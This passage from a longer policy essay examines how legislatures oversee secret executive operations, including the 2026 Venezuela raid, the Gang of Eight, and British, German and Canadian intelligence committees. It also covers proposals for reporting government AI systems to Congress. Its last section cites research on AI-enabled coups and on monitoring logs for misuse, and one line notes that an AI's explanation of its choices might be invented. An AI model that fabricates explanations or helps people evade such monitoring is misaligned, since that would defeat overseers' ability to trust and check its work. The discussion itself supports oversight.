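The administration then planned to post less on CAPNET, according to Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak*. An administration source complained that the assessment had leaked almost immediately after officials posted it, and saw no reason to do the same again. Officials also stressed that analysts had written the assessment within 24 hours, from satellite photos, and had given it low confidence. It may well have been wrong, but when officials publicly call an operation a complete success, overseers have good reason to want early evidence to the contrary.

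The claim that Congress was the source rested on timing. Johnson went further and said that Democrats had offered the documents for others to see, as quoted in Axios' *Leaks are a problem*. Himes agreed that the leak was unacceptable but objected to "unsubstantiated speculation" as a reason for cutting off Congress. The timing is some evidence, but timing also led investigators toward Congress in 2017, and they charged nobody with those leaks. The analysts who wrote the Iran assessment had it before Congress did, and presumably so did the officials who would use it to decide whether to bomb the sites again.

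Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon was investigating the leak with the FBI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pete Hegseth announces intelligence leak investigation as Pentagon hit with more controversy*. Two days later, Himes and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to the attorney general and the FBI director. Crawford and Himes (2025) wanted a robust investigation and promised to review their own committee's controls. They said they were "aware of no evidence suggesting who was the source" and expected agencies to keep sharing classified reporting in full.

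The letter does not clear Congress, but even Crawford, who had told Axios that he was furious about the mishandling of classified information, did not endorse the administration's claim. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the committee and a former FBI agent, made a better argument for the administration. He said that officials are often afraid to speak honestly in briefings because they don't trust Congress to keep quiet. If so, a reputation for leaking makes officials somewhat less candid with Congress, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

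### The raid on Caracas

Trump approved the Venezuela raid at 10:46 p.m. on January 2, 2026, and troops captured Maduro and his wife in Caracas before dawn. Republican leaders said they had no advance notice, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026).

The Washington Times (2026) reported the administration's reasons for not notifying Congress before the raid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the raid a "trigger-based mission," meaning it could begin only under certain conditions. Commanders had checked those conditions night after night, so advance notice would have meant telling legislators that something might happen in the next 15 days. Rubio also said the raid was at its core an arrest, which did not require notice. Trump said that "Congress will leak, and we don't want leakers." He also said the Venezuelans already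 knew the Americans were coming at some point, because so many ships were nearby.

Some legislators who had received no notice defended the decision to withhold it. In an interview that SWARK Today (2026) transcribed, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the lack of notice was "probably one reason why it didn't leak" while the troops waited four days for the right weather. He also compared the raid to an FBI arrest of a drug trafficker, which nobody reports to Congress in advance. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told The Washington Times (2026) that the operation required "such a small, small circle of knowledge."

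Jeffries said that Trump had neither obtained authorization nor properly notified Congress, according to Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). Republican objections were milder and mostly not about notification. Senator Mike Lee at first questioned the constitutional basis for the raid, but accepted it after Rubio told him the strikes had protected the people carrying out the arrest warrant. Representative Don Bacon welcomed the raid but worried that Russia and China would use it to justify their own invasions. Even Cramer thought it was fair to ask the administration to declassify its legal reasoning, which at first it shared with Congress only in secure rooms.

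The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden also depended on surprise. The Obama administration still briefed the Gang of Eight on the events leading up to it, according to Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* (2026). The eight therefore knew something about the operation in advance, though they may not have known which night it would happen.

### Who knew before Congress did

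*The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* learned about the Venezuela raid shortly before it was due to begin. They held the story for several hours after the administration warned them that publishing it could endanger troops, according to Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026). Semafor did not identify the newspapers' sources, but legislators who knew nothing about the raid could hardly have been among them. Cotton was therefore only partly right that the secret had held, since it reached two newspapers whose editors chose not to publish it before the raid.

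The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* describes another alleged misuse of the secret. Prosecutors accused a soldier involved in planning the raid since about December 8 of betting on it through Polymarket, a website where people wager on future events. They say he began placing bets on December 27, staked about $33,000 in total and made a profit of about $410,000. If so, his bets put a hint about the raid's timing on a public market a week before it happened. Reports of unusual trading appeared only after Trump announced Maduro's capture.

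In a third case, a grand jury in Maryland indicted a contractor who worked as a systems administrator. Prosecutors allege that he downloaded classified information about Venezuela and gave it to a *Washington Post* reporter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Contractor in classified-documents leak case indicted on six counts* (2026). At a hearing, a prosecutor said the contractor had told investigators that he was angry about "recent government activity," CP24 (2026) reported.

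This evidence suggests that secrets about Venezuela were already exposed to the ordinary risk of leaks within the executive branch, which spent weeks planning the raid. It doesn't show how discreet the Gang of Eight would have been.

### The risk of one early leak

The strongest argument for withholding notice is that a single early leak could have gotten people killed. Helicopters carried commandos and FBI agents into a hostile capital, and seven service members were wounded even though the raid was a surprise. The eight could not have vetoed the raid, so on this view, telling them would have put troops at risk for very little oversight.

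Rubio's point about timing strengthens the argument, because a longer wait gives people more time to leak. But the added risk depends heavily on how likely each of the eight is to leak. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks within 15 days is about 0.3 percent. If the temptation to talk about an imminent raid gives each a 1 percent chance of leaking within those 15 days, the chance is about 8 percent. A commander could reasonably refuse to take the second risk. Nobody has published evidence showing which figure is more accurate.

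The argument is strongest for the date and the method of the raid. The administration could have withheld both and still told the eight in December that it was considering seizing Maduro, and on what legal grounds. Rubio rejected even a vague warning, but Trump himself said the Venezuelans already expected the Americans to come. Notice in December would have given the eight time to object privately to the President before he gave the order. A call after the helicopters had taken off would have carried much less risk, but would have come too late for any objection to matter.

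### How the legal label decides who must be told

The covert action rules, including the Gang of Eight procedure, do not cover traditional law enforcement by American agencies or routine support for it. If the raid was an arrest with military support, those rules did not require the President to make a finding or notify the intelligence committees. The administration already had the charges it needed for an arrest. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Operation Absolute Resolve*, the Justice Department had indicted Maduro in March 2020, almost six years before the raid.

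It is doubtful whether a commando assault on a foreign capital counts as routine support for an arrest. But the covert action rules probably did not apply, because they cover only operations in which the United States means to hide its role, and Trump announced this one within hours. The law professor Michael Glennon told PolitiFact that the raid "simply cannot fit" the definition of covert action (Jacobson, 2026).

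Other notice rules did cover military operations of this kind. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending troops into hostilities. A separate rule for military missions to capture a particular person requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees only afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that prior notice is not typical for sensitive military activities that support a larger operation.

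| How the executive describes the operation | Who in Congress must hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
| Military mission to capture a particular person | The four defense committees | In writing, generally within 48 hours afterward |
| Sending troops into hostilities | Congress | Consultation beforehand where possible, and a report within 48 hours |
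| Ordinary arrest | Nobody | Never |

The arrest label therefore mattered most in the argument about war powers. On January 13, the Justice Department released a redacted Office of Legal Counsel memo on the raid. The office argued that the operation was not war in the constitutional sense and that the President has inherent power to order the arrest of fugitives abroad, according to Lawfare. Its lawyers expected armed resistance and treated this as a reason to send military forces to protect the people making the arrest. By that reasoning, a more dangerous arrest justifies more military force and is still law enforcement. Jeffries rejected the label and called the raid "an act of war," Poynter reported.

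The President also has a large say in whether the label applies. An analysis in Just Security found that the memo set out the arguments but left the decisive judgments of fact and law to him. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why the Trump administration is calling the Maduro mission a ‘law enforcement’* asked how far the same reasoning could extend to other foreign leaders indicted in the United States. Trump has threatened similar operations in Colombia, Cuba and Mexico.

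Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* explains that the covert action rules did apply to a separate CIA operation in Venezuela, which Trump had publicly confirmed. A legislator could therefore have received everything the law required about the CIA's work against Maduro's government without knowing that troops were about to seize him.

The executive could make a similar choice about how to label the example system. The intelligence committees would have a weaker claim to be told about the system if the executive described it as an aid to criminal investigations rather than as intelligence collection, even though it would read the same data and recommend the same people for surveillance.

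### Notice before the 2026 strikes on Iran

The administration did alert the Gang of Eight before its next major operation, the attack on Iran with Israel. On February 24, 2026, four days before the attack, Rubio briefed the group for an hour. He phoned them again the night before the attack and reached seven of the eight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). The Pentagon notified the armed services committees after the strikes began.

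| Operation | Republicans in the Gang of Eight told beforehand | Democrats told beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, June 2025 | All four | Schumer only, without the country's name |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | None | None |
| Iran, February 2026 | Whole group briefed four days earlier | Whole group briefed four days earlier |

The strikes went ahead even though the eight had known about the plans for four days. This is weak evidence about the Venezuela raid, since bombers and missiles are less exposed to a leak than commandos on the ground. But it shows that the administration was willing to trust the eight with plans for a major attack less than two months after Trump said Congress would leak.

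According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarizing a *New York Times* report, Rubio also did not mention in the February briefing that the administration was considering overthrowing Iran's leadership. If so, the eight could hardly have weighed the plan properly. Himes objected to what he heard, but the administration attacked anyway. In a statement after the strikes, Himes (2026) said he had told Rubio that military action in the region "almost never ends well for the United States" and that a conflict could escalate unpredictably.

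The search for leakers has also reached some of the highest-ranking American officers, who took polygraph tests in an investigation of leaks about weapons stockpiles, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

In January 2026, Senate Republicans voted to dismiss a resolution that would have limited further attacks on Venezuela. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which lets them set the committees' agendas from January 2027. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies.

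The administration treated January and February differently by choice, since no rule had clearly required it to brief the Gang of Eight before either operation. A stricter covert action law would probably not have changed that, because neither operation fell under covert action law. To guarantee notice, Congress would have to require it for acts the executive can't relabel, such as sending troops across a border to seize someone, and specify how far in advance the eight must be told.

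## Cross-party secret committees in other democracies

In 2025 and 2026, the eight American leaders heard about military operations only when the administration chose to tell them. Britain, Germany and Canada each have a standing committee of legislators from several parties, with its own staff and a legal right to documents. These committees have time to study how intelligence agencies work, but ministers can often keep them from examining ongoing operations.

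### Who chooses the members

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each nominee's own House then votes on the appointment. Ministers cannot serve. The members elect their own chair, and in July 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's preferred candidate.

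In Germany, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, elects the Parliamentary Oversight Panel (PKGr) from its members and sets its size. The panel's law, *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (Gesetze im Internet, 2009), requires each candidate to win votes from a majority of all Bundestag members. The government therefore does not pick its own overseers, but the parties that support it can keep an opposition party off the panel. In 2025 the Bundestag rejected both candidates from the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party.

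Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has a chair and up to ten other members. Department of Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) allows the committee at most five members of the House of Commons from the governing party. The Prime Minister recommends the members and the chair, and the government can remove them.

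Canadian committee members also cannot claim parliamentary privilege, a protection legislators normally have, if they reveal a secret. This applies even to a speech in Parliament, which prosecutors can use as evidence. Narcity's *Court affirms law curbing spy watchdog members* put the maximum sentence at 14 years in prison. The law professor Ryan Alford argued that Parliament could not remove this privilege without amending the constitution. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his argument by eight votes to one in May 2026, in *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026).

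### What the committees can read and publish

| | Britain (ISC) | Germany (PKGr) | Canada (NSICOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine | As many as the Bundestag decides | Up to 11 |
| Vetting and secrecy | Official Secrets Act | Lifelong duty of secrecy; the panel's law requires no clearance for members | Clearance, oath and loss of privilege |
| Staff | A small secretariat | A standing commissioner and parliamentary employees | A secretariat under an executive director |
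| Right to documents | Most material, but not on current operations | Files, stored data and entry to agency offices | Any information related to its work, with exceptions |
| What the government may withhold | Current operations and some sensitive material | Material that touches sources, privacy or the core of executive responsibility | Cabinet secrets, sources' identities, police investigations and some operational details |
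| Who controls publication | The Prime Minister can remove material | Two-thirds of the members present can release an assessment | The Prime Minister can order a revised version |

Germany's panel has the strongest powers to inspect the intelligence services directly. It can demand original files, enter any office of the three services at any time, and question officials, who must answer truthfully. Its standing commissioner, a full-time official with a five-year term, investigates on its instructions with the same powers. Employees of the services can also report problems to the panel without going through their superiors.

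If the German government refuses a request from the parliamentary oversight panel, the responsible minister must explain why. The panel can take the dispute to the Constitutional Court, but only if two-thirds of its members agree, so an opposition minority cannot sue alone. The duty to inform the panel is also limited to information that the German services control. If an AI system combined German intelligence with an ally's, the government might need the ally's permission to show the panel the complete log.

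Canada's committee may read even privileged legal advice. In 2010, the Obama administration declined to promise Congress access to such advice. The Canadian committee has no right to anything from which a reader could infer a confidential source's identity, so it would probably have no right to the example system's log entry on the shipping clerk, because of the harbor report. If a minister refuses to provide operational secrets, the decision is final and the committee cannot challenge it in court, but its annual report must state how many times ministers refused.

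In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee agrees to cut a passage from a report only after the agencies show how publishing it would do damage, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2013-2014*. If the committee and the agencies still disagree, the Prime Minister decides, but the published report must disclose that something is missing.

The Prime Minister can also delay a report. The ISC sent its China report to the Prime Minister on May 15, 2023, and asked for a reply within ten working days, but received one only on June 21. Its report on Russian influence was due in March 2019 but came out in July 2020, six days after a new committee elected Lewis as chair. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought the government had delayed the Russia report because of its conclusions rather than to protect secrets.

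In one recent case, the Intelligence and Security Committee controlled what the government could withhold. In February 2026 the House of Commons demanded government papers after allegations that the former minister Peter Mandelson had leaked sensitive information. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) explained that the committee would review the papers and had approved the government's proposed redaction to one of them.

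### Leaks and missed wrongdoing

Nobody publishes a count of leaks from these committees. In May 2006, German newspapers published findings from a confidential report about the foreign intelligence service's spying on journalists. The panel had commissioned the report but had not yet released it. Officials outside the panel had also seen it, so the source may not have been a panel member. Canada's penalties ought to deter leaks more than Germany's or Britain's, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they do.

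These committees' failures to learn of wrongdoing are better documented. In 2007 the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) reported no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in extraordinary rendition, the transfer of a detainee to another country where there is a real risk of torture. In 2013 the committee gained wider powers, including access to the agencies' original documents, which made it much less dependent on what the agencies chose to tell it. In 2018 it reported 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones that others proposed.

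The British government also did not tell the ISC about a serious leak of its own. In 2022 a defense official accidentally released the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The government obtained a court order that barred disclosure of both the breach and the order itself. The ISC announced an inquiry in July 2025, within a week of the order's end.

Germany's panel learned only in 2015 that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had spied on friendly governments for years. A bill published by the Bundestag the following year created the post of standing commissioner and specified which events the government must report.

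### A report within 72 hours

In 2026, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposed a duty to tell such committees about AI weapons soon after the government authorizes them. It concerns systems that can start a cyberattack without a person approving each one. The proposal has four levels:

- **Technical attribution** establishes which state's system acted.
- **Operational attribution** establishes which unit or commander deployed it.
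- **Command attribution** establishes whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out and failed to prevent unlawful ones.
- **Democratic accountability** requires an oversight body to review the evidence on deployment and command, then publish a finding with the secrets removed.

The first three levels concern legal responsibility between states or for individuals, and a government could satisfy them without telling anyone at home. The fourth level would require it to notify the oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing an offensive system that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive systems would be exempt.

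The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the deployment and assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects but omit the underlying evidence. The committee would therefore learn roughly what it could from a signed authorization, and much less than from raw logs.

Officials could easily write an empty notice, so the committee could also question in closed session the technical staff who reviewed the system. The paper argues that keeping a false story consistent under questioning is harder than writing one, though it acknowledges that there is no known direct test of this in secret oversight. If the duty to notify began only once officials had settled who was responsible, they could avoid it by never settling the question. The paper therefore ties the duty to the authorization.

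The paper scores oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. The criteria are whether each body has a legal right to secret material, can compel answers, meets in closed session, can publish findings, and has a remit that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six bodies have legal access and closed sessions. India's defense committee has neither.

But a 72-hour notice concerns a particular operation that is about to start or has just started, and the laws that grant committees access often exclude such operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, past, present or planned. France's may not see current operations or the instructions authorities have given about them, which would include the authorization. The paper concludes that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the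 notice today, and only for operations under intelligence law. Its explanation is that governments gave legislators access to secrets on the understanding that they would not second-guess operations in progress.

To check its scoring, the paper used three separate runs of a language model to score the same laws. The runs agreed with each other on 30 of 36 items but exactly matched the paper's scores only 53 percent of the time. All three runs also produced the result that only the American committees could clearly receive the notice. This is weak support, because three runs of one model may repeat the same misreading.

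### What British and German law allows

The paper is too pessimistic about Britain. It quotes the rule that the ISC may consider an operational matter if the committee and the Prime Minister agree that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. But the same subsection lets the committee consider any operational matter that the Prime Minister asks it to examine, or any information that an agency or department provides voluntarily. Neither provision excludes current operations.

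The original bill contained only the restrictive rule. Parallel Parliament's record of the *Justice and Security Bill* debate (2012) shows a member of the House of Lords calling it "too restrictive" and proposing changes. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) has since said it has looked at current operations "on numerous occasions" with ministers' agreement.

So the ISC could lawfully receive a 72-hour notice now, but it could not insist on one. It could use its powers to demand documents if the Prime Minister asked it to examine a current operation, but if an agency volunteered information, it would have to work with whatever the agency sent. The paper is therefore wrong that British law prohibits the notice, but right that the executive can prevent the committee from reviewing current operations.

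German law does not explicitly ban the panel from reviewing current operations either. The government must inform the panel of events of special importance without being asked, and of other matters on request. The closest thing to a ban is the government's right to withhold matters at the core of executive responsibility, which the Constitutional Court has long understood to include decisions that ministers are still preparing. An AI system already in use would seem to be past that stage, though the government could still refuse details to protect its sources.

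The paper also does not credit the panel with the power to compel answers, although officials must answer truthfully and the government must meet the panel's requests without delay unless it has grounds to refuse. The paper is right that the panel oversees the domestic, foreign and military intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. The panel would therefore oversee an AI system at the BND but not the same system in a military cyber unit.

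The paper recommends Canada's law as a starting point for reform, although Canada is not among the six. NSICOP, Canada's committee of parliamentarians, may review any national security activity unless it is an ongoing operation and the minister decides that a review would harm national security. The minister must give reasons and tell the committee when the operation ends. Under the paper's proposal, the minister could still postpone a review but not the 72-hour notice.

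### AI systems that never stop

Canada's rule works for an operation that ends, such as a raid or a single cyberattack. The example system might run for a decade, with engineers updating it every few weeks. If a minister treated the whole system as one ongoing operation, NSICOP might never get to review it. In Britain, the ISC's ordinary right of review covers only finished operations, so it would need the Prime Minister's request or the agency's cooperation for as long as the system ran.

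One solution is to review the system separately from the cases it handles. The British restriction applies to "any particular operational matter," but the ISC may examine an agency's policy and administration at any time. Canada's NSICOP can also review the legal and administrative framework without waiting for operations to finish. Both committees would have a good case for seeing the example system's authorization, rules and overall error rates while it was running.

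Raw logs are harder, because many entries concern people who are still under surveillance. If each of the example system's 2,000 yearly recommendations led to 90 days of surveillance, about 500 cases would be open at any time, and overseers could examine the other 1,500 from the past year. But an official who wanted to hide the 12 opposition politicians could keep their cases open by extending the surveillance. The law would need to set a deadline after which overseers could read even open cases.

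When Parliament was considering the Canadian law, one legislator asked how a committee could have the capacity to follow numerous ongoing operations (openparliament.ca). This is a serious objection to reading every log entry as it appears, but a weaker one to a quarterly review comparing a few hundred cases, which a small technical staff could manage.

An AI system also keeps running during elections, when there may be no committee. The ISC's members lost their posts when Parliament dissolved on May 30, 2024, and their successors did not elect a chair until December 18. In those 202 days, the example system would have recommended about 1,100 people for surveillance. Germany avoids this problem by keeping the old panel in office until the new Bundestag elects a new one. Canada's government must appoint a new committee within 60 days of Parliament's first meeting after an election.

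### Eight leaders or a standing committee

The main advantage of a standing committee is that someone can spend months on the records. The Gang of Eight normally learns about a covert action from the officials who want to carry it out. Germany's commissioner, by contrast, can visit the agency, read the files and question the people who wrote them. NSICOP's secretariat can hire lawyers and technical specialists, who could search the example system's log for patterns that a politician would not find in a briefing.

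Staff increase the risk of a leak. Suppose a full NSICOP of 11 had ten staff with the same access. If each of these 21 people had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 19 percent, compared with 8 percent for a group of eight. But if each person's chance of leaking were only as high as Grimes's highest estimate, and 2,000 officials already knew the secret, informing the committee and its staff instead of the group of eight would raise the total risk from 38.9 to 39.1 percent.

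A committee of ordinary legislators also has less political power than American party leaders and may hear about an operation later. The leaders can take an objection straight to the President, and the law normally entitles them to notice before a covert action begins. None of the three foreign committees has a comparable general right to advance notice, and none controls the agencies' budgets, although the German panel takes part in discussing them.

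The ISC does not fully control its own budget either. In an April 2026 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), a minister said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the committee's request for more money and resources. The committee therefore needed the agreement of a department it partly oversees.

Members also lose some of their freedom to speak. McGuinty (2021), then NSICOP's chair, said that he and his colleagues were "necessarily circumspect" in Parliament and in public. In Britain, ISC member Theresa Villiers withdrew from the committee's Iran inquiry in 2023 so that she could keep speaking publicly about Iran.

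## Proposals for reporting high-risk government AI to Congress

An oversight committee can review an AI system only if it knows the system exists. Two American legal scholars, Ashley Deeks and Cullen O'Keefe, have proposed ways to make sure Congress knows. Deeks wants the President to sign a document for each high-risk system and notify committees. O'Keefe wants to bar AI from some government work until Congress passes a law approving the particular system. Forethought has focused on the records a system produces once it is running.

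### Deeks's AI Determination

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a law modeled on the covert action statute. She is a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council. Her law would cover AI tools that:

- could start an armed conflict or the use of nuclear weapons on their own;
- start the use of physical force on their own;
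- lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people; or
- could cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

Deeks condenses this list into a test that covers a tool if it poses a significant risk of loss of life, or if its unauthorized disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to American diplomatic or military relations. The test leaves out detention and prosecution, so Congress would have to decide whether to cover a tool that leads to imprisonment but endangers nobody's life.

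Before an agency could use a covered tool, the President would have to sign an "AI Determination." The determination would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use is necessary for national security and breaks no law. The President would also have to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, which a covert action finding does not require.

The President would then have "a short period of time" to notify "certain congressional committees." After that, the committees would have to hear about significant failures and significant changes in how agencies use the tool. Deeks's wording would let an agency switch the tool on before the committees heard about it, unlike the normal procedure for covert action.

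If presidential approval proved too slow, Deeks would let Cabinet-level officials approve systems for their own agencies and report to their own committees. If the Pentagon ran the example system, the Secretary of Defense might then notify only the defense committees, even though intelligence agencies supplied much of the data.

Deeks developed the idea in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025) lists the book's main proposals for Congress, including a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. In a preview of the book in Just Security, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggested that if Congress cannot agree on a full statute, it should at least require reports on national security AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. She also suggested a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. According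 to Carnegie Mellon University, she was still recommending presidential approval in a 2026 lecture.

### Committees instead of eight leaders

Deeks's article does not propose a Gang of Eight option. Notice to the two intelligence committees would reach about 40 legislators, and notice to the two armed services committees would reach more than 80. But if Congress closely copied the covert action statute, it might also copy that statute's Gang of Eight exception.

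The executive would probably ask for an exception that let it notify only the Gang of Eight. Deeks's test selects tools partly by how much damage their disclosure would do, so Congress would be entitled to hear about the tools that a President would most want to hide from it. If the exception followed the covert action rules, the President could renew limited notice every 180 days for as long as the system ran. A narrower exception would be safer. The full committees could get the system's description and legal grounds, while only the Gang of Eight learned especially sensitive details, such as which foreign phone network the system reads.

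### Where the comparison with covert action fails

Patel works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. She objects that notice rules are written for separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. She asks whether Congress should see its data, its results, an inventory of them, or case studies, and which AI-assisted decisions should trigger a notice.

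Covert actions can also last for years, and the law already requires notice when they change significantly. For AI, a significant change is hard to define. If engineers updated the example system every three weeks and had to report every update, Congress would get about 17 notices a year, most of them about trivial fixes. Deeks proposes requiring notice only for changes in use. Congress might then never learn that engineers had replaced the underlying model, and after a few years the document the President signed could describe a system that no longer existed.

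It would be better to measure what an update does. The agency could keep 500 old cases and run them through the system before and after each update. If five recommendations changed, the agency would not need to notify the committees. If 40 changed, or if the system became harsher toward one of two otherwise identical groups, it would send them the figures without any names. Outside auditors would have to replace the test cases regularly, because engineers could tune the system to pass a fixed set.

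The signer of an AI Determination is also less able to explain what follows than the signer of a finding. In the interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that presidential approval and hearings could get past government secrecy but not the obscurity of the AI itself. Deeks conceded that they probably could not overcome that obscurity directly, but argued that if committees kept asking why a system chose one target over another, officials would have a reason to build systems that give explanations. Congress could also cut off funding until a system became accurate enough. Deeks accepted that an AI's explanation might be invented, so a committee would do better to rely on measured error rates.

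Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, raised a different doubt at an event covered in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. He questioned whether AI, if generally accurate, is fundamentally different from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. If it isn't, the existing duty to keep the intelligence committees informed might be enough. But that duty did not stop the White House from hiding the NSA's surveillance from most committee members.

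The signature requirement is the part of covert action law that transfers best to AI. A President who has signed a Determination cannot easily deny knowing about the system. Deeks also expects the requirement to bring in lawyers from several agencies, as it has for covert action. The NSA's surveillance might have had a stronger legal basis from the start if more than one Justice Department lawyer had reviewed it.

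### O'Keefe's ban until Congress approves

O'Keefe proposes that Congress first list the government work in which AI is most open to abuse. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. A statute would then prohibit AI in this work unless Congress had approved the specific system. He compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars regular troops from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Officials who deliberately broke the ban and vendors who deliberately helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

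Agencies could still build and test prototypes with generous funding, and would brief committees on their progress. When a system was ready, the President would send Congress a proposal containing its technical description, safeguards and test results. The proposal would set out who could use the system and for what purposes, how overseers could check it, and what changes the agency could make later. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill. The bill could include an expiry date, or a clause canceling the approval if the agency broke any safeguard.

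O'Keefe would let Congress approve some classes of AI in advance, such as narrow systems that are unlikely to displace many civil servants. For an approved system, the law could allow security fixes and interface improvements but prohibit riskier new uses. Such a law would address updates more directly than a presidential finding does, though Congress would still have to decide how to treat a new underlying model that does the same job.

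Congress would have its own AI research office to judge these proposals, with separate majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be strongly protected. Members could try out prototypes at the office. Some staff would have clearances and secure computers for examining classified systems, so a minority-party senator in Rockefeller's position would have engineers to consult.

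### How open debate could leave less to keep secret

O'Keefe bases his argument on democratic consent and does not discuss leaks, but his procedure could also reduce what the government has to share in secret. If Congress debated a bill to approve the example system, the public text could state that the system combines purchased location data with intercepted calls, and that analysts must record a reason for every request. It could also forbid surveillance of any legislator or candidate without a judge's order. These provisions would not identify an informant or a target.

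Once the law was public, nobody would need a secret briefing to learn that the system existed or what rules it had to follow. Overseers could ask narrower questions, such as how many legislators and candidates the system had recommended for surveillance that quarter. If the agency truthfully answered 12, Congress would learn of the problem without reading any log entries. Detecting a false answer of zero would still require someone to check the log, perhaps with cryptographic methods that let an outsider test a record without reading all of it.

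Existing surveillance law suggests that this division can work. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a public law, allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. Patel notes that it covered nearly 300,000 targets in 2024. The surveillance court has also released redacted opinions that show how some programs operate and whether agencies followed the rules. The public can therefore debate the rules without knowing who the targets are.

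However, Congress does not always legislate in the open. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee approved its latest annual bill behind closed doors, as it usually does. Intelligence bills also come with classified annexes. If an agency put everything important about a system in an annex, the public would have little of substance to debate. Some secrecy would still be legitimate, because a system's value may depend on adversaries not knowing that it can combine two kinds of data. In that case, Congress could debate the limits on the system's use openly and leave the technique in the annex.

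### Forethought's recommendations and the missing vendor records

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) covers the more extreme danger that a few people could use AI loyal to them to seize control of a country. It recommends that AI developers share information on who uses their systems, for what, and with how much computing power, especially for military work. If publishing this information would endanger national security, the paper recommends still giving it to several legislators from every major party, along with executive officials and expert bodies.

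Like the Gang of Eight, this proposal includes members of both parties, but Forethought does not limit the group to eight. It also wants independent auditors to have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and any redactions are justified. The Gang of Eight rule does not provide for such auditors.

But developers may not have the information to share, because government contracts often bar them from keeping any data, as Forethought acknowledged in its 2026 article. A company under such a contract cannot report how an agency used its model, and it has no copy of the agency's log if someone there deletes or changes it.

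There is a good security reason for these contracts. If the example system's vendor kept the raw logs on its own servers, its administrators could read them and hackers would have another target. Forethought instead recommends that the government log its own use of AI comprehensively and designate the logs as federal records. That designation would limit when an agency could destroy the logs, but the agency would still control the only copy, so overseers would still need a way to detect tampering.

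Forethought also wants automated systems to flag suspicious AI behavior to a court or congressional committee. The 2025 report recommends that reviewers look for patterns across many sessions, because misuse can resemble legitimate work in any one of them. For example, a single request about a politician's foreign contacts may look routine, but a dozen similar requests from the same official should raise suspicion.

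Suppose an automated check screens the example system's 2,000 yearly recommendations. It flags 90 percent of those that involve politicians and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers would get about 31 entries, 11 of which would involve politicians. Reading these entries, less than 2 percent of the log, would be far more likely to expose the abuse than reading a random sample of the same size. But the official behind the surveillance must not be able to edit the list of politicians or switch off the alerts.

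Forethought also recommends giving GAO more capacity to audit national security AI and changing the law so that whistleblowers in secret programs can talk to Congress. Both would help if an agency left something out of its log.

### What Congress was asking for in 2026

Legislators have been trying to get much more basic information. Wilkinson reported that Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing on White House AI records by November 11, 2026. They also wanted to know about vendor contracts, access controls and past incidents involving chatbots.

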